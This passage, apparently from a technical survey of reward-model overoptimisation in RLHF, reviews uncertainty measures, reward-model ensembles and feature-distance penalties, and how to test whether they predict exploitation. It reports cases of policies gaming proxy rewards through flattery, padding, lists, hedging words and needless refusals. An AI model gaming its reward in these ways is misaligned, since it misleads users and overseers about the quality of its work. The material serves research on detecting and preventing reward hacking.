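Zhang and colleagues' main method, AdvPO, instead penalises the distance between the policy's average features and those of a set of good reference responses. This penalty has the same form as the limit on exploitability above, with M in place of H. It is less pessimistic than a per-response penalty because errors in opposite directions can cancel. A policy that wrote pure flattery half the time and curt replies half the time would have average features of zero and no penalty, while a per-response penalty would subtract 3.48 points on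 average. The average error is also zero in that case, but AdvPO would not flag either kind of response.

AdvPO's summaries beat PPO's by 75% to 18%. When PPO could use the same reference responses, AdvPO led by only 55% to 39%, and sampling error could explain that gap because the test used only 100 posts. Much of the improvement on summaries may therefore have come from the reference responses rather than the uncertainty estimate.

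### Exploits as outliers

A standard reward model's features contain a lot of information unrelated to human preferences. InfoRM, a reward model design from 2024, tries to discard it. An encoder compresses each response into 128 or 256 noisy numbers, and a small network predicts the reward from them. The training objective favours correct predictions of human choices and penalises the encoder for keeping other information about the response.

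Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend the design into a detector. They calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the compressed features s over responses from the reference policy, then measure each new response's Mahalanobis distance:

√((s − μ)′Σ⁻¹(s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large if reference responses vary little in that direction. Its connection to the linear bound assumes that the labelled responses are independent draws from the reference policy and that their features average zero. With N comparisons, H is then about 2NΣ, and the feature distance is about the Mahalanobis distance divided by √(2N). Unlike the feature distance, the Mahalanobis distance therefore does not shrink as annotators label more pairs. The assumptions are only approximate, since two responses to one prompt tend to share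 features and InfoRM's final network is not a simple weighted sum.

The detector flags a response if fewer than 1% of reference responses should lie as far out, assuming normally distributed features. With 128 features, a typical reference response would be at a distance of about 11.3, and the cutoff would be about 13.0. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). In practice, the method also transforms the features to bring out local differences and filters the reference responses so that their features are closer to normally distributed.

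The detector was checked against GPT-4's labels of reward hacking in responses from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. GPT-4 looked for severe repetition, needless refusals and off-topic answers. In plots of the compressed features, the responses it labeled as hacked consistently lay far from the reference responses, while other responses from the trained policies stayed close. MOP was low early in training and rose sharply when the outliers appeared. With a standard reward model, stopping training at that point produced a better policy than using a KL penalty.

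The plots show a clear separation, but they do not show what share of outliers GPT-4 judged to be hacked or what share of hacked responses the cutoff caught. The criteria also favour the detector, because they cover repetitive, evasive and irrelevant answers, which look unusual. A fluent answer with a false claim would meet none of these criteria.

Miao and colleagues found that whether outliers indicate hacking depends on both the reward model's features and the distance measure. In a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered than in InfoRM and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Within InfoRM, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance, and cosine distance was near zero for almost all responses. It is therefore risky to assume that an outlier in any given reward model's feature space is an exploit.

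They also used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during PPO. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts on the resulting policy for Llama2-7B, as wins, ties and losses in per cent:

| Test prompts | Against InfoRM with no penalty | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
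| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 |

The feature penalty helped most on the two sets of safety prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some needless refusals. On the other two sets, it added little to InfoRM but clearly beat the KL penalty, which apparently also limited useful changes.

### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity without a covariance matrix. Their method, caution, adapts a technique for making reinforcement learning agents explore. In that technique, a network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching states where the prediction is poor. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

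1. Freeze the reward model and take its internal features T(x, y) from an early or middle layer. The main experiments use layer 10.
2. Sample responses from the reference policy and train a smaller network P to predict their features. This needs prompts but no preference labels.
3. Score each of the n candidate responses by r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², and return the one with the highest result.

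The double bars mean the length of the difference between predicted and actual features. The prediction should be accurate for responses like those in step 2 and poor for others. Each of the two terms is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 before they are combined.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the responses, and OASST, a small open reward model, scored them. True reward was the correctness of the final answer. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K training problems, so MATH-500 tested it on harder mathematics and BigBench-Hard on other kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent. The last column gives the results of choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the proxy reward.

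| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BigBench-Hard. Accuracy still fell from its peak on all three, by 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard, so caution did not remove overoptimisation. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with caution.

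With the reward model alone, accuracy fell from its peak by about 8, 3 and 16 points on the three benchmarks, although best-of-512 has the same KL divergence on all of them if no scores tie. Yu and colleagues also plotted accuracy on GSM8K for OASST and two small Skywork reward models over the same values of n. Accuracy rose and then fell with all three reward models, but the curves differed, and OASST performed best.

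The gain depends on using the reward model's own features, because unfamiliarity in arbitrary features was a much weaker guide to bad selections. When the predictor learned to match a network with random weights, the best λ for caution gave 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512. The reward model's features gave 81.0% at that setting, and the reward model alone gave 71.2%.

Large predictors that closely resembled the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but led to lower final scores on GSM8K (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). A predictor that generalises too well can also reproduce the features of unusual responses, so its prediction error no longer flags them. The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on how the predictor fails, and it does not estimate the reward error in points.

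The paper's theory, which clarifies the link to the linear bound, assumes that typical responses vary only in some feature directions, and that the proxy is correct in those directions but can have any weights in the rest. Training never changes a linear predictor's behaviour in directions absent from its training data, so the predictor's squared error approximates the squared length of the response's features in those absent directions. In the flattery example, if a predictor were trained on responses that varied only in completeness, its error would grow with flattery.

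If features are normally distributed and true reward varies as much as the proxy's false component, best-of-n obtains about 71% of the highest true reward available among its n candidates, however large n is. With caution, this share approaches 100% as n grows. But in this model true reward keeps rising under ordinary best-of-n, only more slowly, so the theory does not reproduce the collapse on BigBench-Hard.

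### Familiar mistakes and novel successes

Both familiar and unfamiliar responses can be right or wrong. On MATH-500, the most familiar of 512 responses was correct only 11.9% of the time. Penalizing unfamiliar responses also doesn't correct a reward model's error on common ones, as in Wahi's five-response example.

Familiarity still carried some information about correctness. At n = 1 there is only one response to pick, so every method has the same accuracy, which cannot exceed the reward model's best accuracy at any n. A single random response on BigBench-Hard was therefore correct at most 17.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the most familiar of 512 responses. The most familiar response also beat a random one by at least 1.0 points on GSM8K and 0.4 points on MATH-500, but differences that small could be noise.

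Some of that information may concern format. The instructions for one GSM8K example told the model to end with its answer after a special marker. Among 1,000 responses to a laundry problem, the one the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the marker, and caution moved it from first place to 996th. For a problem about a pet shop, caution moved a correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems many responses contain the right answer in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. Discarding every response without the marker would show how much of the gain came from filtering out badly formatted responses, but their additional comparisons are with other sampling rules, such as the chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues.

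Novel successes are harder to test because the theory assumes that true reward does not depend on unfamiliar directions, so a response can never be better because of what is new about it. To see what happens when this assumption fails, suppose the poorly covered feature in the two-feature example is useful examples instead of flattery, and each unit is worth 1.7 points. The annotators' preference for the response with more examples in 7 of 10 pairs fits a value of 1.7 about as well as a value of zero. The response with four units now has a true reward of 6.8, more than twice that of the very complete answer, but its penalised score is still −0.09.

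Feature distance has an advantage over a density ratio because it can be small even for a very complete answer that is extremely rare under the reference policy, since the labels cover completeness well. The InfoRM experiments suggest that policies can improve a lot along familiar feature directions. On Anthropic-Helpful, Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the same model trained with a standard reward model and lost 13.9%, while its responses stayed close to the reference responses in InfoRM's features.

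How strongly to penalise unfamiliar responses depends on how accurately the reward model scores them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the best setting on GSM8K gave the penalty 80% of the weight, while on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard the penalty alone beat the combined score. They could identify the best setting because these benchmarks have answer keys.

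## Disagreement between reward models in RLHF experiments

Feature distance needs only one reward model, but a developer with more computing power can train several separately and compare their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. If one model overrates a response by accident, the others should score it lower, so the spread of scores, called ensemble disagreement, can reveal the error without gold scores. Each extra model takes more memory and computing time, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model.

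### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Each turns the scores of several reward models into one proxy reward:

- The mean rule takes the average score.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The variance-penalised rule takes the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

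Suppose five reward models all give a sound answer 1.5. Four of them correctly give an exploit 0, but the fifth gives it 10.

| Rule | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | −6.0 |

Averaging reduces the error from 10 to 2, but an optimiser would still choose the exploit. The other two rules are forms of pessimism, and both rank the sound answer first, but they can also penalise good answers. If four models score an excellent answer 4 and the fifth wrongly scores it −6, its scores have the same mean and variance as the exploit's.

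These rules assume that the models' scores share a zero point, which preference training does not provide. Suppose two models agree except that the second adds 5 to every score and the first overrates an exploit by 3. The variance is 6.25 for an ordinary response and only 1 for the exploit, so the exploit gets the smaller variance penalty. The worst-case rule always returns the first model's score, so the second has no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that is often overlooked.

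### Early results with a gold model

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data and changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion and the main proxies had 44 million. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators.

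They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (70% in the paper's abstract). With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, while the two pessimistic rules did not.

In PPO without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Ensembles also helped with larger reward models and more training data, and four members usually did about as well as five.

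The researchers also tracked the variance among the models' scores during PPO. Under the mean rule, it nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the variance-penalised rule with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. Optimisation therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed more, and the penalty largely prevented this. The variance curves do not show whether the responses with the most disagreement also had the largest reward errors.

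As in other gold-model experiments, a consistent bias in the gold model could never count as a mistake. With human labels, every reward model may learn the annotators' biases, in which case the ensemble shares the resulting errors.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preference data for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing factual news summaries, they used labels indicating whether one text follows from another.

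They also pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

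The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on both tasks with human preferences, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. When one model picked a response, models with the same pretraining seed rated it higher than models with different seeds did, so an ensemble built from a single pretrained model will miss some errors.

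Best-of-n results for Reddit summaries fit this pattern. A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, compared the selected summaries with the initial policy's. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule, the win rates were 90% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model.

How the reward models' scores were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the worst case generally did worse than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's ratings fell under hard optimisation most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Evaluation by a separate language model not trained on the preference data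 showed more reward hacking than evaluation by the larger reward model, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can share the proxy reward models' errors.

Different pretraining seeds still did not remove reward hacking:

- On the assistant task, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists.
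- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which makes factual mistakes easier to avoid.

Policies trained against individual members of a reward model ensemble changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

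In the two-feature example from the previous section, chance choices in ten comparisons gave flattery a weight of 0.85, although its true value was zero. If the reward model adjusts only the two weights, its training loss has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same 0.85. An ensemble of any size would show no disagreement about the purely flattering response, although the reward error for that response is 3.39.

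Training each member on a random resample of the comparisons would reveal the problem. The members' weights for flattery would then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, or 2.8 points for a response with four units of flattery. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because reward models trained on less had higher validation loss and performed worse. Resampling would not reveal a bias present throughout the labels.

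Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for the mean rule. They treat the ensemble members as independent draws from all the reward models that a training process could produce. As the number of members n grows, the true reward of the KL-regularised optimum approaches that of a policy optimised against the average of all those possible models, with the difference shrinking like 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the ensemble leads to the best policy available at that KL penalty, but if it is biased, the policy exploits the bias however many members there are.

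If every member overrates a response by 2 points and adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of five members has an error of about 2 ± 0.45, and the average of 100 has one of about 2 ± 0.1. The typical spread among members is 1 in both cases and would be the same without the shared 2 points. The theorem is also little help in deciding how many members are enough, because its constant can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest size a score can have. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is nearly 5 billion.

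Reward models may share some errors that do not come from the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half the pairs. When half the pairs are swapped, the labels contain no information about which response is better, yet the models' scores had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, up from 0.16 with clean labels. The experiment did not test ensembles, but several members of an ensemble could easily share a preference for length that appears without useful labels.

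### One formula for the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that can consist of the ensemble members' scores. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescales. The resulting pessimistic reward is

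r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β) over the members)

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is too large and r̃ approaches the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. Expanding the logarithm and keeping the first two terms gives the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β), which is the pessimistic score for normally distributed rewards mentioned earlier.

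Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it. Let the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84. With β = 0.1, the two low scores dominate the average of exp(−r/β), so

r̃ ≈ −0.1 · log(0.2 · e²⁰) = −2 + 0.16 = −1.84

The variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β) = 5 gives 1.2 − 5 · 2.84, or about −13.

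| β | Exact formula | Variance-penalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −141 |

A value of −13 is far below every member's score and can reverse a unanimous ranking. If all ten models give another response −5, they all score the suspect response higher, but the variance-penalised rule scores it 8 points lower. The exact formula cannot reverse a unanimous ranking, because raising any member's score always raises r̃.

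Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance-penalised rule as the default for small ensembles, although it is the rule that fails in the ten-model example. They recommend it because the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

The link between λ and β does not match how researchers have used the rule. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimisation with a KL penalty of 0.01. The formula gives λ = 50 for that penalty, but they used λ = 0.1 in their PPO variance measurements. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's β need not equal the strength of the KL penalty, and that a freely chosen λ may compensate for inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

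Uncertainty by itself doesn't require pessimism either. A Bayesian version of the same argument has no adversary and reverses both signs in the formula. In the ten-model example it gives 1.98, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean.

Now suppose all ten models give 2 to a bad response with a true reward of 0. The mean and the lowest score are both 2, the variance is zero, and the exact formula gives 2 for every β, so none of the rules reduces the reward error of 2. If all ten models give a sound answer 1.5, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of 0.1 would raise the odds of the bad response relative to the sound one by a factor of about 148.

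### Comparing uncertainty methods on fixed pairs

Training several complete reward models is only one way to get a spread of scores. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four cheaper methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small scoring networks, all reading the features of one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of a shared model.
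- A model trained with DPO, scored 20 times with a different random part of its final features switched off each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
- A Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty is the feature distance √(z′H⁻¹z) from the previous section.

Each method gives a score and an uncertainty, which together define an interval. As described earlier, a preference counts as confident only if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The main ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

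CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. A method that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, with 40 confident correct predictions and 4 confident mistakes, scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

Ensemble members can agree on a preference even when the score intervals for the two responses overlap. If three members score two responses at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), all of them prefer the first by one point. But the scores for each response have a standard deviation of 2, so intervals of two standard deviations either side of the means overlap almost completely. The training term that centres scores near zero makes this kind of overlap less likely.

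The researchers trained the methods on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. Model size and initialisation had the largest effects. The two methods that used frozen features did much better when those features came from a model already trained as a reward model. With features from a general language model, they did worse than the other two methods, which depend less on the quality of the initial features. The gains from increasing model size diminished, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

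*RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimisation to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from other factors that affect a training run. Its results therefore concern response pairs that were not selected for high proxy reward, as an optimiser's responses would be.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with one reward model that predicts several quantiles of a response's rating, and uses the median as the proxy reward. The method, UARM, then uses held-out ratings to choose intervals wide enough to contain the actual rating 90% of the time.

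UARM works with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. In the paper's example, four responses score 9 on average. A padded, repetitive response scores 20 and gets an advantage of +1.66, while a helpful one scores 8 and gets −0.15.

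UARM treats the width of each interval as noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the signal variance, then multiplies each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

It also divides by the signal's standard deviation instead of the group's. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others. The padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, and the helpful response's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. Training still encourages the exploit, though less than before, and still discourages the helpful answer. This is because a weight between 0 and 1 cannot change the sign of an advantage. Subtracting a penalty from the score can.

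The experiments measure how well each method predicts ratings on the half of a test set where it reports the least uncertainty. The table gives the mean squared error, with a random half for comparison:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
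| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets. Each method selects its own half of the test cases and makes its own predictions, so the table does not show whether the lower error comes from better uncertainty estimates, better predictions or easier test cases.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but these results involve no policy training, and the paper leaves broader tests of it to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable when optimisation changes the distribution of responses. Even without such a change, a reward model whose intervals have 90% coverage can be exploited. If 5% of responses deserve a rating below their interval, a sample of 100 contains at least one of them 99.4% of the time. Selecting for high scores favours the responses that the model overrates most.

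### Different scores for equally good responses

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what they call oversensitivity, where a single reward model gives different scores to equally good responses. For example, a policy asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 could correctly answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. One Skywork reward model gave these answers −1.3 and −19.3, and gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8.

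Ordinary accuracy tests can miss oversensitivity because they usually compare a better response with a worse one. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance.

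A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still have low specificity. Suppose quality is measured in whole points, and the reward model adds an error between −0.5 and 0.5. A worse response never scores higher than a better one, but equally good responses almost always get different scores. An optimiser can raise the proxy reward by choosing among equally good responses, without improving the true reward. Exploitability is then positive even though the policy is no worse. This becomes harmful when the optimiser can gain more from such differences than from real quality.

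Their remedy groups responses with similar scores and uses each group's rank as the reward. They score each response four times with Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the variance of its score, then calculate the probability that two responses' rewards differ by less than a threshold Δ. Responses share a group only if this probability exceeds a cutoff for every pair in the group.

More uncertainty makes two responses less likely to share a group under this rule. For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the cutoff is 0.8. If two scores are 5 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, the probability is 0.96 and the responses share a group. If each standard deviation is 8, the probability is 0.58 and they don't. Uncertainty has this effect for any cutoff above one half, including all those in the paper. An uncertain exploit with a high score could therefore keep a rank of its own, although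 using ranks limits how far ahead it can be.

On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, grouping raised specificity for all four reward models tested but lowered discriminative ability. For the GRM model, specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5% and discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Averaging the four dropout scores did not help, and for GRM it lowered specificity to 32.0%.

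To test exploitation, the researchers trained reward models on data in which 10% or 20% of pairs rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and the rest rewarded following instructions. With 20%, a policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and got worse at following instructions as training continued. Grouping the scores reduced both problems.

They also used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four existing reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the paper counts none as significantly worse. But with only three runs per setting, one failed run can keep a large drop from counting as significant. This happened in one comparison on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy was 51.6% with raw scores and 33.4% with grouped scores, but a failed run had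 raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points.

### What disagreement measures

Ensemble disagreement measures how much a response's score depends on what varies between the ensemble's members. Different fine-tuning seeds change the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. Different pretraining seeds also change the features, and resampling changes the comparisons. An error that does not depend on any of these produces no disagreement. Disagreement does not measure score overlap between two responses, since every member can give the two responses close scores.

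Response overlap compares how often responses occur, so it can be low when disagreement is also low, as with the list-shaped answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. A rise from 8% to 50% in the share of lists implies a KL divergence from the preference data of at least 0.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least 2.4, even if nothing else about the responses changed, but the ensemble still rewarded the lists. The divergences would detect this shift, but not whether users wanted it.

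Reward models can also disagree when response overlap is high. Coste and colleagues generated their preference data with the same policy they later optimised, so overlap was high when PPO began. Yet the variance among reward models trained on noisy labels was already much higher at that point than among those trained on clean labels. Disagreement can therefore reveal unreliable scores on common responses, which divergence from the reference policy cannot.

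Disagreement between reward models and the gap between proxy and gold rewards often change together during training. When Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries every 2,000 steps, the reward models' rankings of them increasingly diverged, especially under a weak KL penalty and when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. But in the summarisation runs of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, disagreement among the smaller reward models tended to fall as the gap grew.

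## How to test whether a measure predicts exploitation

When ensemble disagreement and reward error rise together in one training run, disagreement may be tracking the error, or both may grow with training. Comparing many reward models can separate these explanations. A useful measure should be higher for the reward models whose errors later grow more. It should also be higher for the responses with the largest errors among an optimised policy's outputs, though a measure can pass either test and fail the other.

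### Ranking reward models

The model-ranking test has four steps:

1. Train K reward models that differ in their data, label noise, size and biases.
2. Compute the measure m for each one without using true reward. This rules out the discrepancy between proxy and gold scores in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.
3. Optimise the same reference policy against each reward model, with the same method and effort.
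4. Use true reward to calculate each model's exploitability X, and compare the ranking by X with the ranking by m.

Spearman's rank correlation scores the agreement. If there are no ties and d_k is the difference between reward model k's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d_k²) / (K(K² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The measure must come from before training or from an early checkpoint, and X must come from a later point.

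For best-of-n, comparing reward models at equal optimization effort means using the same n. Unless scores tie, any given divergence from the reference policy is then the same for every reward model, so it cannot rank them. In reinforcement learning, equal effort can mean the same number of training steps, in which case KL can still differ between reward models, or the same KL, in which case KL cannot be used as a predictor.

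Doubling every proxy score changes X but not which responses best-of-n picks, so researchers can rescale each reward model's scores to have the same standard deviation on reference responses.

Wahi's advice to report true reward separately also applies here, because some scoring errors do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that giving a mediocre response too low a score can speed up learning by keeping the policy from settling on that response.

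### Finding the responses with large errors

The response-ranking test starts with several responses to each prompt from the optimised policy. A response counts as overrated if its reward error exceeds a chosen threshold. For each prompt, the score is the AUC:

AUC = (pairs in which the overrated response has the higher m + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one overrated and one other response)

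The final score averages this over the prompts that have both kinds of response. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5. Comparing responses within a prompt stops a measure from scoring well just by recognising difficult prompts.

A divergence is calculated for a whole policy, so testing single responses requires a per-response quantity instead, such as the density ratio w. The KL and chi-squared penalties both increase with w, so they rank responses to the same prompt identically. A test based on these rankings therefore cannot show which of the two better predicts exploitation.

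Proxy reward is a strong baseline for predicting reward error because the error is proxy reward minus true reward. If the two rewards are independent and equally variable, proxy reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the error. Comparing only responses with nearly equal proxy rewards removes this advantage. Their errors then differ almost entirely because their true rewards differ, so the measure has to identify the response with the lower true reward.

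The responses must come from the optimised policy, because a measure that works on familiar cases can fail on unfamiliar ones. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) shows this in a robotics experiment with an ensemble that predicts how objects move. In familiar conditions, disagreement among its members had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error one step ahead. On a slippery floor, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level.

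Miao and colleagues came close to this test when they compared feature distance with GPT-4's labels of reward hacking. Computing an AUC within prompts would measure how well the distance predicts those labels.

### Baselines to beat

KL, the training step and the average proxy reward cost almost nothing to record. A new measure is worth its extra cost only if it adds information to them. One check is the partial correlation, which removes what a baseline b already explains:

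ρ(m, X given b) = [ρ(m, X) − ρ(m, b) · ρ(X, b)] / √[(1 − ρ(m, b)²)(1 − ρ(X, b)²)]

Suppose a measure correlates with exploitability at 0.7, KL correlates with it at 0.8, and the two correlate with each other at 0.85. The partial correlation between the measure and exploitability, controlling for KL, is only 0.06, so the measure adds almost nothing to KL as a predictor.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) applies a similar standard to a score obtained by probing the policy. Both the score and the rate of reward hacking rise during training, so the researchers test whether the score predicts future hacking better than current hacking does. Checkpoints with a high score and a current hacking rate below 5% reached an average rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints with a low score and a current rate of 15% to 30%.

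The variance of proxy reward under the initial policy is another baseline that takes little compute. Razin and colleagues found that it predicted the increase in true reward less well when they changed the initial policies. The reward models had similar variances under the new policies, so variance barely distinguished them.

### How pooled data misleads

Pooling checkpoints can make a useless measure look predictive. Suppose exploitability grows in proportion to the training step, at rates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 units per step across many reward models. Across all checkpoints from all runs, the step number has a correlation of about 0.87 with exploitability. But at any given step, the step number is the same for every reward model, so it can't be used to tell which one is more exploitable.

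Checkpoints from a single run have the same problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions, with these results early in the run:

| Step | KL | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Step number, KL and proxy reward each have a perfect rank correlation with the fall in accuracy. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that a simple step counter ranked errors as well as ensemble disagreement did when they pooled the steps.

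Mixing different kinds of reward model can also create or hide a correlation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that PPO training results depend on both benchmark scores and whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. For its eight strong reward models from the policy's family, benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but PPO training results range only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the correlation between the two is about −0.2.

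### Comparing ways to evaluate reward models

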